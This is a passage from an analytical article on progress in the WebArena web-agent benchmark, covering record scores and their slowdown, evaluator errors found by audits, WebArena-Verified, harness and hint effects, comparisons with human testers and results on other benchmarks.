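Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 on this scale, compared with 0.20 for going from 50% to 55%. The WebArena record began at −1.78, reached 0.29 in August 2024 and stood at 1.00 in February 2026. It rose by 0.16 a month until August 2024 and by 0.04 a month after that. The pace fell to about a quarter both on this scale and in percentage points, so the approach to 100% doesn't explain the slowdown. A ceiling below 100% might explain it, if the evaluator rejects some correct answers.

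Much of the early speed comes from the 21-point jump of one closed system, AWA 1.5. Without AWA 1.5, Operator, DeepSky and Narada, the best score in August 2024 is the 37.2% of WebPilot, an academic agent that used GPT-4o. The two periods then look much more alike:

| Systems included | Period | Best score at start and end (%) | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Jul 2023–Aug 2024 | 14.4 to 57.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
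| All | Aug 2024–Feb 2026 | 57.1 to 73.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Without closed company systems | Jul 2023–Aug 2024 | 14.4 to 37.2 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Without closed company systems | Aug 2024–Feb 2026 | 37.2 to 73.2 | 2.0 | 0.08 |

Without the closed systems, the curve is smoother but still flattens, starting in February 2025 instead of August 2024. The remaining systems went from 37.2% in August 2024 to CUGA's 61.7% six months later, then took another year to reach 73.2%. In that year they gained about one point, or 0.04 in log-odds, a month, much the same as the full record.

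Including cotomi Act's 75.7% barely changes the recent rate. In November 2026, WebTactix's 74.3% was still the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard, which omits cotomi Act. But the scores added to the leaderboard since February come mostly from small or old models, including GLM-4-32B, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, added in October with a score of about 50%, is also fairly small. The lack of a new record since spring is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could score.

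## How far the scores can be trusted and compared

Since October 2025, each new WebArena record has beaten the previous one by about three points or less. Grading errors can move a score by more than that. The evaluator fails some correct work and passes some incomplete work, and several teams have replaced or overruled parts of it.

### The audited version

ServiceNow researchers checked all 812 WebArena tasks to produce WebArena-Verified, which they published in 2025. They kept the websites but reworded ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and rewrote the evaluator.

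An agent must now reply in a fixed format that states what kind of task it carried out (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and what data it found. If a task is impossible, the agent gives a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of "N/A". The new evaluator converts dates, prices and other values to a standard form before comparing them. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent lists monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the evaluator accepts all three. The evaluator also works from a recording of the traffic between browser and website, so anyone can rescore an old run without setting up the sites again.

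Some of these changes make the test stricter. If a task asks for information, the new evaluator fails an agent that opens the page containing it but doesn't report the information. The original evaluator could pass that run because it checked only the page address.

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives for the agent the auditors tested. The resulting change in success rate can't be calculated without knowing the original number of false negatives. The benchmark also has a "Hard" subset, which contained 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's later documentation, so a score on it means little unless the version is known.

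In March 2026, OpenAI reported 67.3% on WebArena-Verified for GPT-5.4, up from 65.4% for GPT-5.2. Both models could use the page's underlying structure as well as screenshots. In October, *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported 67.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna on 789 of the tasks. These scores are lower than the records on the original benchmark, but those records came from different agents, so the gap doesn't show how much stricter the audited version is.

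Even with better grading, scores still depend on the harness. With three other harnesses, the same GPT-5.6 Luna scored 57.8%, 57.5% and 26.4%. The lowest score came from a system designed for web research, which stores pages as plain text and often loses their buttons and form fields. *Web$hell* keeps each control with its label and reports what changed after every action.

### How many recorded failures are wrong

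*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, including 23 from WebArena. Two language models judged each run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed every case on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the others. The audit classed five of the 23 WebArena failures (21.7%) as correct work that the evaluator had rejected. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a forum, that recommended a single book.

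If this rate held generally, the correction would be simple:

true success rate = s + (1 − s) × w

An agent with a measured success rate of 60% has 40% of its attempts recorded as failures. If 21.7% of those recorded failures were actually successes, its true success rate is 60 + 40 × 0.217 = 68.7%.

But with only 23 cases, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 10% to 42%, which puts the true success rate anywhere from 64% to 77%. Disagreement between reviewers adds to the uncertainty. On the 104 runs that both groups judged, one group said 20.2% of the failures were scored wrongly, and the other said 13.5%.

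The formula also assumes that every recorded success is real, but Dong and colleagues checked only failures. False positives inflate the score. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 176 WebArena tasks use the lenient `must_include` check, while only 45 use `exact_match`. In the example above, the two kinds of error would cancel out if 14.5% of the recorded successes were wrong. Neither Dong and colleagues' audit nor the next one measured that share.

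The second audit used WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four settings and reviewed every failure by hand. In all four, the harness had the model assess each action and keep a written record of its progress. In two, it also gave the model advice on how to do the task.

| Harness | Step limit | Evaluator's score (%) | Corrected score (%) |
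|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Memory and advice | 15 | 29.7 | 37.0 |
| Memory | 25 | 26.1 | 34.5 |
| Memory and advice | 25 | 30.9 | 38.2 |

The reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%, which is at the low end of the range from the July audit. If 10% of failures were wrongly scored, a measured success rate of 60% would mean a true rate of 64%. The usual causes of these scoring errors were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to a site that the evaluator missed, and correct results followed by an invalid final command.

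The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. In the evaluator's scores, the agent without advice completed six fewer tasks when it had 25 steps instead of 15. After correction, the difference was one task.

The evaluator rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that the reviewers counted as successes. If it rejected a perfect agent's runs at the same rate, that agent would score about 75% to 85%. The record scores of 73% to 76% would then be close to the limit, which could explain much of the slowdown since August 2024. The limit is probably higher for the leading systems, because many of them have instructions to tailor their answers to the evaluator.

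GPT-5.5's scores are low for a 2026 model. AgentOccam reached 43.1% on the full benchmark two years earlier with GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks and step limits differ, but the harness probably lowered GPT-5.5's scores. In the best setting, 32 of the 102 remaining failures were caused by scrolling up and down without finding anything new. AgentOccam had removed scrolling to prevent this.

### Surfer 2 and its corrected benchmark

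Surfer 2, an agent from H Company, scored 69.6% on a modified version of the benchmark in October 2025. It works from screenshots alone. OpenAI's o3 plans the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the actions, and one of H Company's own models finds where to click.

Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 tasks that they considered wrongly labelled. Some corrections fixed spelling, such as "canlled" to "cancelled". Others changed the expected answer, such as the number of orders, from 24 to 21. The team also replaced the evaluator's text matching with GPT-4.1 judges, so that answers would no longer pass merely for containing the required text, or fail for harmless differences in wording where the original demanded an exact match. Five judges decide by majority vote, to reduce the effect of any single judge's mistakes.

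These are reasonable aims, and the task corrections respond to real errors. WebArena-Verified addresses the same problem in the opposite way, by removing language-model judges so that the same answer always gets the same verdict. Andreux and colleagues themselves put the error rate of language-model grading at 5–10%.

The 71 corrections raised Surfer 2's score by 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks, from 67.4% to 69.6%. This moved it ahead of Claude Code with GBOX, which reached 68.0% the same month. Both Surfer 2 scores used the five judges. *Surfer 2* gives no score with the original text matching, so the effect of the new judges is unknown.

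### Hints, steps and retries

The agents behind the published scores also received different amounts of help. Surfer 2 used short instructions for each category of task, loosely based on Operator's site-specific hints. Its developers found that small changes in wording could shift accuracy by 5–10% across their tests, which is more than the gap between most successive records.

Gan and colleagues made a rare comparison of an agent with and without such help. Their advice described routes through a site, fields to fill in and things to check, but not the final answers. With 25 steps, the agent solved 20 tasks only when it had the advice and 14 only when it didn't. The net gain of six tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.39). On the 20 tasks solved only with advice, the advice cut the average number of actions from 15.0 to 8.9. On a task about finding the café nearest to a library, incomplete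 advice steered the agent towards the wrong café. Another piece of advice nearly gave away part of the answer.

AgentOccam's results with SteP's strategies were also mixed. Neither test establishes how much hints contributed to the scores of SteP or Operator, whose developers wrote their hints for different agents.

Step limits are hard to compare because systems count steps differently. Operator had a single limit of 200, whereas Surfer 2's planner had up to 20 steps and could hand parts of the task to a navigator with up to 50 steps of its own. More steps give an agent more chances to recover from a mistake, but also more chances to loop or undo correct work.

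Repeated attempts make a larger difference. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with one attempt at each task, but 84.9% when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (pass@10). To benefit from the higher success rate, a user would need a way to tell which attempt was right. Surfer 2 also checks its answers with a language model and continues working if the check fails, all of which counts as a single attempt.

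Even two runs of the same agent may face websites in different states, because changes left over from one task can affect the next. Andreux and colleagues had to repair the map site by hand before they could use it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, prefers audited versions of WebArena for claims that need high confidence.

### The comparison with people

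The human score represents 133 successes on 170 tasks, so its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 84% and includes the scores of every system above 71%. WebTactix's 73.2% has a margin of error of about three points. Together, these uncertainties mean the students' true score could be anywhere from 12 points above WebTactix's to about two points below it. Even this range is too narrow, because only five students took part and another five might have done better or worse.

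The conditions also favoured the agents in some ways. Developers could study an agent's failures, change its instructions and run the same tasks again, whereas the students did their tasks once. Andreux and colleagues say that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance with multiple attempts, but they compare its ten attempts at each task with the students' one. Since half the students' failures were small mistakes, a second attempt would probably have raised their score too.

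cotomi Act's 80.4% on the human subset relies on corrected grading, which creates a similar mismatch. If one in ten of the students' recorded failures should have been a success, as in the WebArena-Lite audit, their score would also be 80.4%. The best agents have therefore come close to this group of students on these tasks, but the evidence is too weak to say which is ahead.

### Results on other websites

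Several published scores are higher on live websites than on WebArena, even though WebArena's sites never change and never block the agent. Surfer 2 scored 97.1% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 popular live websites, compared with 69.6% on WebArena. Online-Mind2Web, which comes from the 2025 paper "An Illusion of Progress? Assessing the Current State of Web Agents", also uses live sites. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on it, according to OpenAI, compared with 67.3% on WebArena-Verified. The earlier agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had scored 70.9% on Online-Mind2Web.

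WebVoyager and WebArena scores don't show that live sites are easier to use, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading. WebVoyager's tasks involve finding and comparing information, while many of WebArena's require the agent to change records or run reports in unfamiliar software. On WebVoyager, Andreux and colleagues used three GPT-4o judges to grade each run from its last five screenshots. They also ran tasks meant for Google on Bing to avoid being blocked.

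Live sites also cause failures that WebArena excludes. Surfer 2 did worst on an online dictionary that used CAPTCHAs and other defences against automated visitors. Dong and colleagues attributed five of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, another live benchmark, to obstacles such as CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

Scores on different benchmarks also rise by different amounts, so someone who follows only one can miss a large improvement. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the score on WebArena-Verified rose by 1.9 points, while the score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified rose from 47.3% to 75.0%. This may be because OSWorld-Verified depends on reading screenshots, which GPT-5.4 does better, whereas on WebArena-Verified both models could also read the page's structure.

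*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether WebArena skills carry over to new sites. It has 300 tasks, each from its own template, on 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Notion and Airbnb. The websites return to their original state before every task, so one task can't affect the next.

The best score in November 2026 was 62.3%, or 187 tasks, achieved by both OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. These coding agents had browser tools and used newer models than those named for the WebArena records, but they scored more than ten points below cotomi Act's 75.7%.

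Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Kerboua and colleagues discarded any task that a language-model agent solved at the first attempt, which lowers scores by design. Almost a third of the tasks involve more than one site, compared with 5.9% in WebArena. Codex scored 52.1% on these multi-site tasks and Claude Code scored 55.2%. The 79 tasks that require listening to audio or watching video explain less of the gap, since both agents scored only 64.3% on the others.

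The harness also made a large difference here. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in BrowserGym's general-purpose agent and 48.0% in OpenCode, another coding agent, although the two harnesses also handled audio and video differently. A model's high WebArena score in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in another harness on unfamiliar sites.
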